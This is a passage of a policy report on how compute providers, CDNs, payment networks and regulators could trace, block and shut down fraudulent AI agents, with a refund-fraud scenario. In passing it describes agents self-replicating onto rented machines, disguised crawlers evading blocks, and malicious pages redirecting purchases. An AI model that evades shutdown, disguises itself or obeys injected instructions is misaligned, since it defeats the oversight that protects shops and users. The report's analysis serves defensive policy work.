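More recent American measures focus on access to advanced chips. The Remote Access Security Act responds to concerns that Chinese companies rent chips abroad that they are barred from buying. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not regard cloud computing as an export. The bill would let BIS require licences for remote access to controlled technology and punish violations. The House passed it by 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026.

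The bill had not passed the Senate by mid-November, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule*. If it does not become law before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that lawmakers are also trying to add chip restrictions to the annual defence bill. One of the proposals would ban remote access from China to the most advanced chips.

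BIS meanwhile used its existing powers to issue a rule on remote access, which took effect on 19 November 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Under the rule, anyone who knowingly supplies advanced chips to a foreign data centre needs a licence if the data centre provides large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China.

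National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that BIS expects chip exporters to keep records of the data centre's own KYC checks. If the data centre does not supply enough information, the exporter must resolve the matter before going ahead. The licence requirement starts at the equivalent of about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to a TechCrunch calculation in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The fraudster's eight chips would be about 1 percent of that.

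None of these measures specifically targets AI agents. Egan and Heim's scheme covers frontier AI developers, and the reporting duty in the 2024 proposal covers foreign model training. The proposal's identity checks address foreign cyber misuse in general, so they could incidentally cover some agents. The Remote Access Security Act and the November rule control foreign access to American technology. The rule's licence requirement depends on the amount of computing power and where the customer has its headquarters, but the rule exempts one kind of software, the commercial recommender systems used by online shops and social media companies, according to The Vanguard USA.

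Two other bills come closer to the problem. The Cloud Security Act, introduced in June 2026, would let compute providers report suspected misuse of their services to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). Its sponsors are also mainly concerned with China. The AI INSIGHT Act explicitly mentions agents. Its sponsor says it would help federal agencies see which agents are on their networks, restrict their access and shut them off, according to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*. It covers only civilian federal systems, so it would not help a shop or its compute provider.

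### The Cato Institute's case against KYC

In November 2026 the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued against broad know-your-customer (KYC) duties for AI. It breaks the case for KYC into eight premises. It accepts as a starting point the first premise, that Americans are generally free to do business and decide for themselves what records to keep, and disputes the other seven. In its example, an AI lab must ask a corporate customer how many accounts it wants, what share of them will do cybersecurity work and what that work involves. The case for KYC is strongest when the duties are limited to high-risk access, such as renting enough chips to train a frontier model.

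Supporters of KYC assume that regulators can define which transactions are risky. Cato objects that "cyber-related activity" could include routine software updates as well as attacks, and that labs would flag every borderline case to avoid penalties. A limit on chips and hours is much clearer because the provider can count both.

The case for KYC also assumes that other measures are unavailable or inadequate. Cato wants governments to test heavier penalties, better-funded enforcement and stronger cybersecurity first. These measures could reduce harm, but courts cannot penalise people whom investigators have failed to identify, and better enforcement might require better customer records.

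Cato also doubts that detailed information leads to timely enforcement, because American banks file millions of reports on their customers and few lead to investigations. A high threshold would at least keep the number of reports small. It is harder to predict whether those reports would be useful, because no comparable scheme for compute has a track record.

The fifth premise is that companies can detect the risky transactions precisely. Cato imagines a security tester at a hospital and a member of a ransomware gang entering the same request. A lab could tell them apart only by learning more about them, and the criminal would lie. He could also split his work across several accounts or run a model on his own hardware. Cato therefore expects KYC to "filter for candor, more so than criminality". Counting chips does not reveal a customer's intentions either. But someone who needs thousands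 of linked chips has few places to rent them and will struggle to pass as a small customer.

The sixth premise concerns the sensitivity of the information. A lab's logs could contain descriptions of security work that reveal companies' weaknesses, which would give a thief a list of targets. Researchers might also stop asking legitimate questions if they knew the government could read them. A know-your-customer (KYC) scheme for compute could use identity documents and rental totals, which reveal less about a customer's work than logs do, though a thief could still misuse the identity documents.

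The last two premises are that detection leads to enforcement and that enforcement serves the public. Cato expects American agencies to have little success against offenders abroad and to pursue startups instead, which would protect the largest AI companies from competition. But a compute provider can refuse a foreign customer without going to court, and a high threshold would exempt most startups.

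Cato accepts KYC where a lab gives a small group of partners early access to its most capable systems. Heim and colleagues also want to confine checks to a few customers, so the two sides disagree less than it first appears. Narrow duties avoid most of Cato's objections because they leave ordinary customers alone, but they would also miss the refund fraudster, who looks like an ordinary customer. To reach him, the government would have to require identity checks for everyone who rents a small machine. Providers would then collect data on huge numbers of innocent people, and a fraudster with a convincing stolen identity could still get through.

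### Shutting down an agent at its provider

Suppose the shops trace the fraudulent orders to a compute provider, which agrees to act. The provider's staff would first suspend the account, so that the fraudster cannot log in or start new machines. Suspension may not stop machines already running, so staff would then have to find and stop every machine in the account, including those in other regions. If they stopped the machines first, the account might automatically replace them, using software that many customers run for this purpose.

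Staff also need to preserve evidence. A snapshot is a copy of a machine's disk at a particular moment, and it may contain the agent's program, instructions and logs. Stopping a machine usually leaves its main disk intact but erases its memory, where the agent may hold its current task and the keys to other services. To keep the memory, staff would have to copy it before they stop the machine. They could cut the machine's network connection before copying, so that the agent cannot place more orders. With confidential computing, the copied memory would remain encrypted. The provider can keep a snapshot without reading it while investigators seek permission to open it.

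Suspending a whole account can also harm bystanders. If the account belongs to a company that runs agents for thousands of users, all of those agents may stop. Heim and colleagues mention milder measures, such as turning off only the suspicious workload or reducing the customer's computing power. To use them, the provider has to know which of the company's machines runs the harmful agent, and will probably need the company's help to find out.

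The shutdown covers only the provider's own machines, so the fraudster's copies at the second provider keep running. If he rented machines through a reseller, the provider's records list only the reseller, which would have to identify him. Each additional company takes time to contact, and some may not reply.

An agent might also try to rent a new machine for itself. In tests published in 2025, before the current generation of models, the UK AI Security Institute found that AI models could do some of the tasks self-replication requires, such as setting up rented machines, but struggled with others, including passing identity checks. A human accomplice could pass those checks for the agent.

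The fraudster could also move the agent to a computer he owns, where no compute provider can switch it off. If he uses an open-weight model, whose developer has published the files needed to run it, he can download another copy at any time. The agent would still have to reach the shops over the internet and pay for the goods.

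## Content delivery networks and the blocking of agents

If the refund fraudster runs his agent on his own computer, he no longer needs a compute provider, but his orders still reach the shops through their CDN. The CDN can refuse the orders if it can tell them from honest customers' orders.

### How a CDN relays and reads a request

Websites encrypt their traffic so that outsiders cannot read it on the way. A CDN usually can, because the website's owner authorises it to decrypt the traffic. An order passes through the CDN in four steps:

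1. The agent's software looks up the shop's domain name and receives the network address of a CDN server instead of the shop's own.
2. The CDN server presents a certificate for the shop's domain, which shows that it may act for the shop. It then agrees on encryption keys with the agent's software.
3. The CDN decrypts the order and checks it against its own rules and the shop's.
4. If the order passes, the CDN forwards it to the shop, normally over a second encrypted connection.

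Without decryption, the CDN could not store copies of pages or find an attack hidden in a form. Some CDNs also sell a simpler relay service that leaves the encryption intact. With this service, they see addresses, times and amounts of data, but not the order itself.

| Part of the visit | What a CDN that decrypts traffic can log |
|---|---|
| Connection | The visitor's network address, the network it belongs to, the time, and how the visitor's software sets up encryption |
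| Request | The page, the user-agent string, the language setting, cookies and any signature |
| Form | Names, delivery addresses, passwords and messages |
| Response | Whether the request succeeded, how much data the site returned, and whether the CDN intervened |

Ordinary logs usually leave out what visitors type into forms, although that text passes through the CDN. Many shops also use payment forms that send the card number straight to a payment company.

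A fraudster can write anything in the user-agent string. The network address is harder to falsify because he needs a working one to receive replies, so he can hide his own only by sending his requests through another machine.

A shop sees only its own visitors, while a CDN can compare visits across all the sites it serves. It could notice that the same unusual software placed orders at six shops within an hour, even if each order came from a different IP address. If a fraudster uses a common browser, though, the orders will resemble those of many innocent customers.

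### Detecting agents that do not identify themselves

A CDN has to infer whether an unsigned request comes from an agent, and the simplest clue is the pattern of traffic. A visitor who opens hundreds of pages a minute, or returns at exact intervals, is probably a program.

The visitor's software and network provide further clues. A browser fingerprint is a combination of technical details, such as the browser version, the screen size and the way the software sets up encryption. If the user-agent string identifies the browser as Chrome but the encryption settings don't match Chrome's, the string is probably false. An IP address in a data centre also suggests automation, because few people browse from there. Cloudflare's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) acknowledges that such information is imprecise and that sites can also use it to track people for advertising.

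CDNs can also observe behaviour throughout a visit. Cloudflare's Precursor runs in the visitor's browser and records mouse movements and scrolling, according to The Next Web's *The web is now mostly bots*. A CAPTCHA, by contrast, tests a visitor only once, and modern bots can often pass it.

Many shopping agents are hard to detect because they control a real browser with a genuine fingerprint. The origin of their requests may still reveal them. Meta's Muse runs in the cloud, and in a sample of its traffic 99.3 percent of requests came from cloud and CDN infrastructure, according to Help Net Security's *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta* (2026). But some agents can also run on the customer's own computer. Maynard, in *Silent Agents Are Already on Your Site*, reports that OpenAI's dots sign their requests in the cloud but not when they use the customer's computer.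 OpenAI advises customers to try using their own computer if a site blocks the cloud browser.

Even a reliable sign of automation would not show whether the customer authorised an action. Maynard, who works for the CDN company Akamai, points out that an agent may log in to a bank account with a password the customer gave it. The bank then cannot tell from the request whether the customer wanted a particular transfer.

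It is hard to tell from detection companies' figures how often they are wrong. Arkose Labs, a fraud prevention company, found that personal agents identify themselves less than 3 percent of the time, according to Help Net Security's *Arkose Labs expands Agent Trust Manager to govern agent sessions* (2026). The true figure could be lower, because Arkose can count only the agents it detects, or higher, if it mistakes some people for agents. The announcement does not include an error rate. To measure one, a company would need traffic whose origin it already knows, such as visits from its own test agents.

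### The dispute between Cloudflare and Perplexity

In August 2025, Cloudflare accused Perplexity of disguising its crawlers. Cloudflare's *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives* (2025) describes complaints from customers who had blocked Perplexity's two declared crawlers but found that Perplexity could still obtain their content.

Cloudflare tested whether Perplexity would stay out of sites that blocked its crawlers. It created several new websites that no search engine had indexed, disallowed all bots in robots.txt, and added rules that blocked Perplexity's declared crawlers. When Cloudflare's staff asked Perplexity about the sites, it still gave detailed answers about their content. Cloudflare reported that when a site blocked the declared crawler, requests came from software posing as Chrome on a Mac. The requests also reportedly used IP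 addresses outside Perplexity's published list and switched between networks. In the same test, ChatGPT's crawler stopped when robots.txt disallowed it or when it reached a block page.

Cloudflare then used machine learning and network signals to fingerprint the disguised crawler. It attributed 3 to 6 million requests a day to this crawler, across tens of thousands of domains, compared with 20 to 25 million from Perplexity's declared crawler.

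Perplexity rejected the accusation. According to a copy of The Verge's report on thevergetoday.pages.dev, the company said that its agents fetch pages only when users ask for something specific. It also said that Cloudflare had wrongly attributed to it 3 to 6 million daily requests from Browserbase, a remote browser service that Perplexity used only occasionally.

The test sites are strong evidence that Perplexity, or a service working for it, fetched pages their owner had closed to bots. Perplexity's point about user requests does not refute this, but it does raise the question whether robots.txt should apply to pages fetched at a user's request. OpenAI's practice is less clear than Cloudflare's test suggested, since Search Engine Journal now warns that ChatGPT may bypass robots.txt when it fetches a page for a user.

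The evidence for the daily total is weaker. If Perplexity reached the test sites through Browserbase, a fingerprint based on those visits could also match Browserbase's other customers. Cloudflare did not publish an error rate for the fingerprint. A Browserbase signature alone would not have shown who ordered each session, but Browserbase's customer records could have.

Cloudflare also had a commercial interest in the dispute. A month earlier, it had begun blocking AI crawlers by default and launched a service that lets websites charge them.

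### How much traffic comes from agents

The best-known figures on automated traffic come from Radar, Cloudflare's public data service. Bots made 57.4 percent of requests for web pages in June 2026, according to Observer. Radar counts requests for HTML, the file that contains a page's text and structure. VPNCentral's *Bots Now Outpace Humans in Cloudflare’s Web Page Traffic Data* notes that this count excludes total bandwidth, apps, streaming, gaming and email.

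Counting only HTML probably raises the bots' share, because a person who opens a page usually downloads one HTML file and dozens of images and scripts, while a crawler may take only the HTML. Cloudflare's *The bot-dominated Internet* puts bots at nearly one third of all internet activity, and the difference in counting could explain much of the gap between that share and the HTML-only one.

Only some of Radar's bots are AI agents. VPNCentral reports that AI bots of all kinds averaged 4.2 percent of HTML requests in 2025.

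Agents that browse for a user make few of the requests that DataDome, a company that sells bot protection, attributes to "AI agents". Help Net Security reports that DataDome recorded nearly 25 billion such requests in the third quarter of 2026, but two Meta crawlers made almost half of them. Agentic browsers, which include Muse and ChatGPT's cloud browser, made 58.2 million requests in September, less than 1 percent of the quarter's monthly average for all "AI agents".

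Requests from agentic browsers were growing quickly, however, up from 12.5 million in August. Muse became fully available on 22 September and made a third of September's requests. Without Muse, the total still more than tripled. These figures cover only agents that DataDome recognised on its own network, so they would exclude well-disguised agents.

### What site owners can see and control

In November 2026, Cloudflare added a category for personal assistants to its security analytics. According to AiSeek's *Cloudflare adds personal-agent analytics across security and account-abuse tools* (2026), site owners can see which agents visit, how many requests each one makes and how this changes over time. They can allow each supported agent, block it everywhere or block it only on pages with advertisements.

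AiSeek's Japanese edition adds that a site owner who selects an agent can see the pages it requested, the site's responses and the networks it used. Sites with Cloudflare's Account Abuse Protection can also see how many accounts use each agent and which users it represents. A shop could use this to find an agent linked to an unusual number of new accounts. But the refund fraudster's agent would appear under its own name only if Cloudflare already recognised it.

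Akamai recommends different rules for different parts of a site. A shop could let agents browse its catalogue while checking every purchase for signs of automation. Maynard warns against exempting an agent because its fingerprint looks familiar, since any bot that imitates the fingerprint would get the same exemption. Many businesses had apparently not yet set such limits in the second half of 2025. According to Maynard's figures for that period, commerce companies on Akamai's network took no action beyond monitoring on more than 90 percent of AI bot activity and allowed about three quarters of the rest without restriction.

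Arkose Labs sells a similar system, which can allow, monitor or block agents separately at sign-up, login, checkout and money transfers. It also assigns each agent an identifier, which is meant to stay the same when the agent changes networks, receives an update or uses several accounts. Arkose derives this identifier from its own observations, so the fraudster could not leave it out, as he could a signature. He could still try to change the features Arkose observes.

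### From one site's block to a network-wide block

A shop that has linked the fraudulent orders to a particular fingerprint can write a rule that blocks every request with that fingerprint, or only those made at checkout. If the shop is unsure, it can have the CDN issue a challenge, a test that a person should pass more easily than a bot. The CDN enforces the rule on its own servers, so the orders never reach the shop, but the rule doesn't protect other shops.

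Site owners can also block broad categories of bots. In *Your site, your rules*, Lee and Becker describe controls that let all Cloudflare customers manage bots used for search, for training AI models and for acting on a user's behalf. Cloudflare announced that from 15 September 2026 it would block agents and training crawlers by default on new customers' pages with advertisements. It planned to apply the strictest relevant rule to crawlers with several purposes, so a site that blocked training would also block Googlebot, which Google uses for both search and training.

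A CDN can extend a block across its network through a managed rule, which it writes and updates for its customers. In the Perplexity dispute, Cloudflare added the disguised crawler's fingerprint to a managed rule that even its free customers could use, and removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots. Lee and Becker say that Cloudflare blocks unverified bots by default, and they call the loss of trusted status across more than 20 percent of web domains "a deterrent with teeth". This penalty may deter a company that depends on web access, but the fraudster has no trusted status to lose. A managed rule could still stop his agent at many shops at once if they all used the rule and the fingerprint was accurate.

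An inaccurate fingerprint would cause harm just as widely. If Perplexity was right about Browserbase, Cloudflare's rule may have blocked requests from other companies that used the service. Blocking a network address can also cut off innocent people, because customers of a mobile operator or a VPN may share one. A site can reduce this harm by limiting requests instead of refusing them all. In Cloudflare's example, a site allows ten requests per second from an ordinary address and a hundred from a shared one.

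When a site blocks a whole agent, none of the agent's users can use it there, whatever they have done. Maynard recounts that Amazon shut Muse out of its store on 20 September 2026, saying that the agent did not identify itself and appeared to store customers' passwords. Such blocks may affect many people, since Biometric Update reports that 68 percent of US adults in SEON's survey said they used an AI agent for a personal task at least once a week.

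### Where a CDN's reach ends

A CDN can block requests only to the sites it serves. The fraudster could move to shops that use another CDN or none at all. He might also find the network address of a shop's own server and connect to it directly, unless the shop accepts connections only from its CDN. An agent used to gather information rather than buy goods has even more options. When Cloudflare blocked Perplexity's disguised crawler, Perplexity answered using other websites, though in less detail.

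Agents can also communicate without visiting a website. Two agents on rented machines can exchange messages over a direct connection, and agents on the same machine can share files. Neither exchange would pass through a CDN. If one agent stole a customer list and passed it to another this way, the CDN might have a record of the theft but not of where the list went.

A CDN also offers less protection once an agent has broken into a company's systems. The agent can move between machines on the internal network, copy files and delete backups without sending anything through the CDN. Blocking the route it used to get in may not remove it, because it may have created new accounts or opened an outgoing connection to another server. The company would have to disconnect the affected machines and replace any stolen passwords itself.

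## Payment systems and the refusal of agent transactions

The refund fraudster's agent may get past a shop's CDN, but the shop will not send the goods until someone pays. The shop's bank, the card network and the card's issuer can each refuse a card payment. Since 2025 the card networks have been adding steps that let these companies recognise an agent's purchase and check it against what the user allowed.

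### One purchase through a card network

Suppose a user wants an agent to buy a pair of running shoes, and the agent's provider has joined Visa Intelligent Commerce, Visa's payment service for agents. Visa describes the enrolment in its guide for developers, and the purchase itself in Visa's product description:

1. The user gives the agent's provider a card number. Visa replaces it with a token, a substitute number that works only for purchases through that agent. The card's issuer may ask the user to confirm the request, for example with a code sent by text message.
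2. The user's phone or computer creates a passkey, a cryptographic key that stays on the device and proves that the user is present.
3. The user picks the shoes and approves the purchase with the passkey. This approval becomes the instruction against which Visa checks the later steps.
4. The agent asks Visa for payment credentials for one shop and one amount. Visa compares the request with the instruction.
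5. The agent hands the credentials to the shop, which sends a request for payment through its bank to Visa.
6. Visa compares the shop's request with the credentials, and the issuer approves or declines the charge.

If a malicious web page persuades the agent to buy from a different shop, the purchase should fail at the fourth step. The sixth step should catch a shop that tries to charge more than the user agreed to. Visa acknowledges that it still needs a way to match the shop's identifier in the agent's records with the one the shop's bank uses. Without one, Visa could not be sure that the shop asking for the money is the one the user chose. Visa also describes the whole service as still being developed and deployed.

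The shop can check an agent itself using the Trusted Agent Protocol, which uses Web Bot Auth signatures for shopping. According to Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol* (2025), the signature also covers whether the agent is browsing or paying, so nobody can use permission to browse to make a purchase. VentureBeat explains that the shop or its CDN then looks up the agent in Visa's registry of approved agents.

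The registry partly solves the problem of self-issued keys, because the refund fraudster cannot add himself to Visa's list. An agent company that joins through an intermediary must supply its legal name, website, location and email address, plus a business number or identifiers from its bank. The intermediary, which Visa calls an agent enabler, must state in every request which company it represents, so Visa can tell the enabler's clients apart in its records.

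With the user's consent, the agent can also use the protocol to send the shop an email address, a telephone number, a loyalty number or a reference to the user's card account. These details speed up checkout and help the shop recognise a returning customer. They also give the shop several ways to link the agent's purchases to the user's earlier ones.

Mastercard (2025) similarly requires agents to register before they can pay through Agent Pay, gives them their own tokens, and promises that shops and issuers will be able to recognise their transactions. An issuer could then set a lower spending limit for agents than for the cardholder, or ask the cardholder about an unusual purchase before approving it.

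None of this stops the fraudster from giving his agent an ordinary virtual card number to type into the checkout form. The issuer would see what looks like a normal online purchase. To make him use the registered system, issuers or shops would have to refuse unregistered agents, and shops have no reliable way to recognise them.

### Records of what the user authorised

In a dispute over an agent's purchase, the shop, the issuer and the user need to know what the user asked for. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) provides evidence of this through mandates, which are signed statements of what an agent may buy and pay. The current specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, defines two. The Checkout Mandate proves to the shop that the agent may buy particular goods, and the Payment Mandate proves to the payment companies that it may pay for them.

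If the user is present, the shop first signs a description of the order, including the goods and the price. The agent passes this description to AP2's "trusted surface", an interface that shows the user the order and collects their signature. A language model must not run this interface, because AP2's designers treat the agent as a possible attacker. The agent then sends the Payment Mandate to the company that holds the user's payment details. If the mandate is valid, that company releases a payment credential, which the agent sends to the shop with the Checkout Mandate.

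A user who will be away signs limits in advance, such as running shoes in a certain size for no more than £80. The mandates containing these limits also name the agent's public key, so another agent cannot use them. Once the agent finds suitable shoes, it signs the final order itself, and the shop and payment companies check it against the user's limits.

An agent could try to use the same advance permission at two shops. AP2 forbids it to present the permission again unless the first attempt was rejected, but a malicious agent would ignore that rule. Neither shop would see the other's order, but the company that holds the payment details could notice the reuse if both purchases went through it.

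Mastercard and Google developed a similar record called Verifiable Intent. Fourez (2026) writes in *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product* that it links the cardholder's identity, the instructions to the agent and the agent's dealings with the shop. Each party receives only the details it needs, which is called selective disclosure. Fourez is Mastercard's chief digital officer, and his claim that trust and privacy "are not tradeoffs" depends on how little information each party needs in practice.

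| System | What the records contain | Who holds or receives them |
|---|---|---|
| Visa Intelligent Commerce | The user's instruction, the agent's requests for credentials, the shop's request for payment and the outcome | Visa; the agent's provider keeps a reference to the token |
| Trusted Agent Protocol | The agent's signature, the purpose of the visit and, optionally, customer and card identifiers | The shop, and its CDN if the CDN checks the signature |
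| Mastercard Agent Pay with Verifiable Intent | Proof of the cardholder's identity, the instructions and the purchase | The cardholder, shop and issuer, each with the parts it needs |
| AP2 Checkout Mandate and receipt | What the agent bought, and whether the shop accepted the order | The agent and the shop |
| AP2 Payment Mandate and receipt | Permission to pay for that order, and whether the payment went through | The agent, the company that holds the payment details, the shop's payment processor and sometimes the card network |

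AP2 links its two mandates with a hash, a short code computed from the order. An investigator who has both can confirm that they concern the same purchase. But the protocol does not specify how long anyone must keep the mandates or how an investigator can obtain them. AP2's designers suggest that a later version could let investigators request the Checkout Mandate automatically, using the transaction number in the Payment Mandate.

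Like other delegation credentials, these records help little against the refund fraudster, who would willingly sign every mandate. His signature would make it harder for him to deny placing an order but would not show whether the parcel arrived.

### Paying with stablecoins

Card payments are better suited to ordinary purchases, such as shoes, than to web pages that cost a fraction of a cent. x402, a payment standard that originated at the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, lets an agent make such small payments without a card or a customer account. It is named after 402, "Payment Required", a standard web server response code. When an agent requests a paid resource, the server replies with this code and a price. The agent then sends a signed promise to pay, called a voucher, which the server checks before delivering the resource.

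Mastercard used x402 in a pilot of Agent Pay for Machines, a service it announced in June 2026. The Block's *Mastercard opens early access to AI agent payments* (2026) describes a demonstration in which a marketing agency asked an agent to prepare a campaign for a protein bar. The agent stayed within the agency's budget and made nine payments to buy social media research from one company and eight images from another. Mastercard said sellers can collect vouchers and redeem them together later.

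The settlement took place on Base, Coinbase's blockchain. A blockchain is a shared ledger that many computers maintain, and anyone can read this one. It shows the sending and receiving addresses, the amount and the time of each transfer, but not the owners' names or what the agent bought. If a seller redeems nine vouchers at once, the ledger may show only one transfer.

The wallet provider can supply some of the missing information. In the pilot, the agent's wallet came from BVNK, a stablecoin company that Mastercard bought in August. Such a company can link a wallet's address to the customer who opened it, and can see when and where the agent spends money. The seller knows what the agent bought. An investigator could trace the address in a suspicious transfer to the wallet provider and ask for the customer's name, much as they could trace a network address to a compute provider. They couldn't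 do this if the agent used a self-managed wallet, which has no such provider.

Cloudflare is building tools for agents to pay and for sellers to charge them. *Announcing Cloudflare Wallets* (Papper) describes an Account Wallet from which a person or company can fund separate Virtual Wallets for its agents. Cloudflare's Monetization Gateway would charge those agents for web pages, data and other services. According to Search Engine Journal, the money goes directly into the seller's wallet, so Cloudflare does not handle it. But Cloudflare checks the payment before passing the agent's request to the website, so it can refuse access.

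Most of this was still unavailable in the autumn of 2026. Cloudflare (2026) stated on 19 August that customers could reserve a wallet name but could not yet use the wallet to hold, send or receive money. The gateway entered a closed test with selected American buyers and sellers at the end of September. *Cloudflare just announced a tool that lets businesses charge AI agents* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that the test uses USDC, a stablecoin tied to the dollar, and that Cloudflare plans wide availability by early 2027.

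If Cloudflare carries out these plans, it will hold unusually detailed records. Cloudflare says every paid interaction will leave a receipt that a publisher can use to prove which agent fetched which page. Unlike a card issuer, Cloudflare could know both the exact page and the account that funded the agent. Agents may withhold their names from sellers, though, and a seller can let an agent try its service without opening an account. The seller might then have a wallet address and a payment but not know which company its customer was.

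### Caps, revoked tokens and frozen accounts

Users and payment companies can stop an agent's payments in several ways:

| Measure | Who can use it | What it stops | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending cap | The user, or an employer that funds the wallet | Payments above the cap | Any number of small payments within it |
| List of approved sellers | The user, or the wallet provider | Payments to anyone else | Harmful purchases from approved sellers |
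| Revoked token | The user, the issuer or the card network | One agent's payments with that card | The user's own purchases, and the agent's other means of payment |
| Removal from a registry | The card network | Purchases at shops that accept only registered agents | Purchases at all other shops |
| Frozen account | The bank or wallet provider | All payments from the account, including those of honest agents | Accounts at other companies |

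Spending caps mainly protect the person whose money the agent spends. Papper gives the example of an agent with $10 to try services that cost a few cents each. At five cents each, the agent can make 200 purchases before it reaches the cap. That is harmless if the agent is comparing weather services, but a scammer's agent could buy a good deal of personal data with the same $10.

The controls also apply to each payment separately. InfoQ's *Cloudflare Wallets Arrives Late to x402* (2026) points out that the software using the wallet has to judge the sequence of payments. An agent could buy a list of email addresses from one approved seller and a bulk mailing service from another, and only someone who saw both purchases would suspect that it was preparing a scam. The refund fraudster is a simpler problem for these controls, because he funds the wallet and sets its limits himself.

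In November 2026 Visa launched an experimental wallet that lets agents earn and spend a stablecoin. CryptoPotato's *Visa Launches AI Agent Wallet That Lets US Users Earn OUSD* reports that the agent asks its owner before every payment by default and cannot raise its own spending limit. The owner verifies the agent with a US Visa card, and one card can cover up to 25 agents. If one of them caused harm, Visa could use the card to find the owner's other agents.

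Other wallets restrict who can receive money. On 24 November, Cashfree, an Indian payments company, launched a wallet that lets agents pay only verified billers and merchants on its own network. According to CIOL's *Cashfree Launches Wallet for AI Payments*, users load money in advance, set spending rules and can revoke an agent's access at any time. A thief who took over the agent could spend no more than the balance and could not send it to their own account unless they had passed Cashfree's checks as a merchant. The restriction also prevents honest users from using the wallet to pay sellers outside the network.

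A payment company can also act against a seller. A shop can accept cards only through a bank, and if that bank closes its account, the shop loses card payments from both people and agents until it finds another. This could stop a fraudulent shop that sells to thousands of agents, and nobody would need to identify the agents. It would have less effect on a seller who accepts stablecoins, because receiving them requires only an address. Governments can also use this power for political ends, by pressing payment companies to drop lawful but unpopular businesses.

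Who can freeze a customer's stablecoins depends partly on who holds the private key to the wallet. A wallet provider that holds the key can refuse to make transfers. If a fraudster holds the key himself, the provider cannot stop him, but the stablecoin's issuer may be able to. Circle, which issues USDC, can block an address from sending or receiving the token, though the fraudster could avoid this by exchanging his USDC for another token before Circle acts. When Cloudflare announced its wallets, it had not named the company that would hold customers' funds, so it was unclear who would be able to freeze them.

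An issuer can decline a card charge within seconds, and cardholders can dispute charges afterwards. Completed stablecoin transfers have no comparable dispute procedure, so a victim usually depends on the recipient returning the money or on someone freezing it. With batched vouchers, the seller delivers before the money moves. If someone freezes the agent's wallet in between, the seller may go unpaid unless the money has already been set aside.

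Payment companies could act against the refund fraud even after the shops have sent the goods, because the refunds go to the fraudster's card accounts. An issuer that notices dozens of disputes could freeze those accounts before he withdraws the money. He would keep the goods he had received but could not use the cards for more orders. The freeze would also block card payments by copies of the agent at both compute providers, if they all used cards from that issuer.

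### Harms that involve no payment

An agent can do serious damage without buying anything. If it breaks into a company with a stolen password, publishes private messages or floods a public comment system with invented opinions, no payment company has a transaction to refuse.

An agent uses electricity and a computer, but someone may have already paid for them. An operator with a monthly cloud contract does not make a new payment each time an agent starts, and if an agent runs on a hijacked machine, the machine's owner pays. Freezing the operator's account might block payment of the next bill, but the agent could still run that day.

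In other cases, a person makes the payment at the agent's prompting. If an agent persuades a pensioner to transfer her savings, her bank receives a genuine instruction from its own customer. Limits on the agent's wallet or a registry of shopping agents would not prevent the transfer. Her bank might notice that the transfer is unusual for her, and the recipient's bank could freeze the money. Both would be using ordinary fraud controls, which work the same way whether a person or a machine persuaded her.

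### What bank reporting yields

Payment companies could also report suspicious agents to the authorities. American banks already report on their customers under the Bank Secrecy Act, a law against money laundering and other financial crime. They must report every cash transaction above $10,000 and identify the person making it and anyone that person is acting for. They must keep the required records for five years.

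The Cato Institute argues against know-your-customer duties using figures from its own researcher, Nick Anthony. According to Anthony, one year of reporting cost $59 billion and produced 28 million reports but only 275 Internal Revenue Service investigations, or about one for every 100,000 reports.

Cato's ratio deserves some caution because it does not measure the full value of the reports. The IRS is only one of the agencies that can use them, and a count of investigations that began with a report leaves out those in which a report helped with an existing case. Dividing $59 billion by 275 also does not give the cost per investigation, because the same spending supports work by other agencies.

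Congress has repeatedly questioned the volume of reports. In 1994 it told the Treasury to cut the number of cash reports by at least 30 percent. In 2001 it found that the volume was again interfering with law enforcement, and in 2020 it ordered the Treasury to reconsider the $10,000 threshold. It also asked the attorney general to report each year on how often the data gave investigators something to act on. Cato considers these efforts failures.

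A threshold based on amounts would work even less well for agents. Some bank customers already split large cash deposits to stay below $10,000, although it is a crime to do this to avoid a report. An agent could split a payment into thousands of parts with almost no effort. The refund fraudster would not need to split his payments, because each of his orders is an ordinary purchase, and the cash rule would not cover his card payments anyway.

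Reports about patterns, such as many new cards followed by many disputes, would be better suited to detecting the refund fraud. They would also include innocent customers, such as a company that gives each of its purchasing agents a separate card and receives a faulty delivery. An issuer that sees such a pattern can pause the cards and ask the customer for an explanation without waiting for the government to read a report. Investigators who later start from a disputed order can ask the issuer about one card instead of searching millions of reports.

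## Opening the records after an incident

Card issuers, compute providers and CDNs can answer an investigator's questions only if they still have the records and can legally share them. Deleting records quickly may make the refund fraud impossible to trace, but keeping them for years also means storing data on the activities of millions of people who aren't suspected of anything.

### Blanket retention, no retention and short retention with a freeze

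Suppose the fraudster's agents start ordering goods on day 1 and claim a refund on each order two weeks after placing it. The shops recognise a pattern on day 35, and a prosecutor contacts the other companies on day 37.

With blanket retention, every company keeps all its records for a fixed time, such as a year. The prosecutor finds the whole fraud in them, but a thief or a curious employee could also find a year of other people's orders, web requests and payments.

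Innocent customers have the best protection if companies keep no records until someone orders them to. But then the prosecutor's order yields records only of what the agents do from day 37 onwards, and none if the fraudster has already stopped.

A compromise is to keep detailed records briefly and delete them automatically, unless someone freezes a specified part after an incident. Lawyers call this preservation, as opposed to retention, which means keeping data about everyone in advance. If the CDN keeps 30 days of logs, a freeze on day 37 is too late for records of the first week of orders but saves the rest, which is probably enough to find a compute provider. If the CDN keeps only seven days of logs and the fraudster stopped on day 28, the records of the fraud are already gone by day 37.

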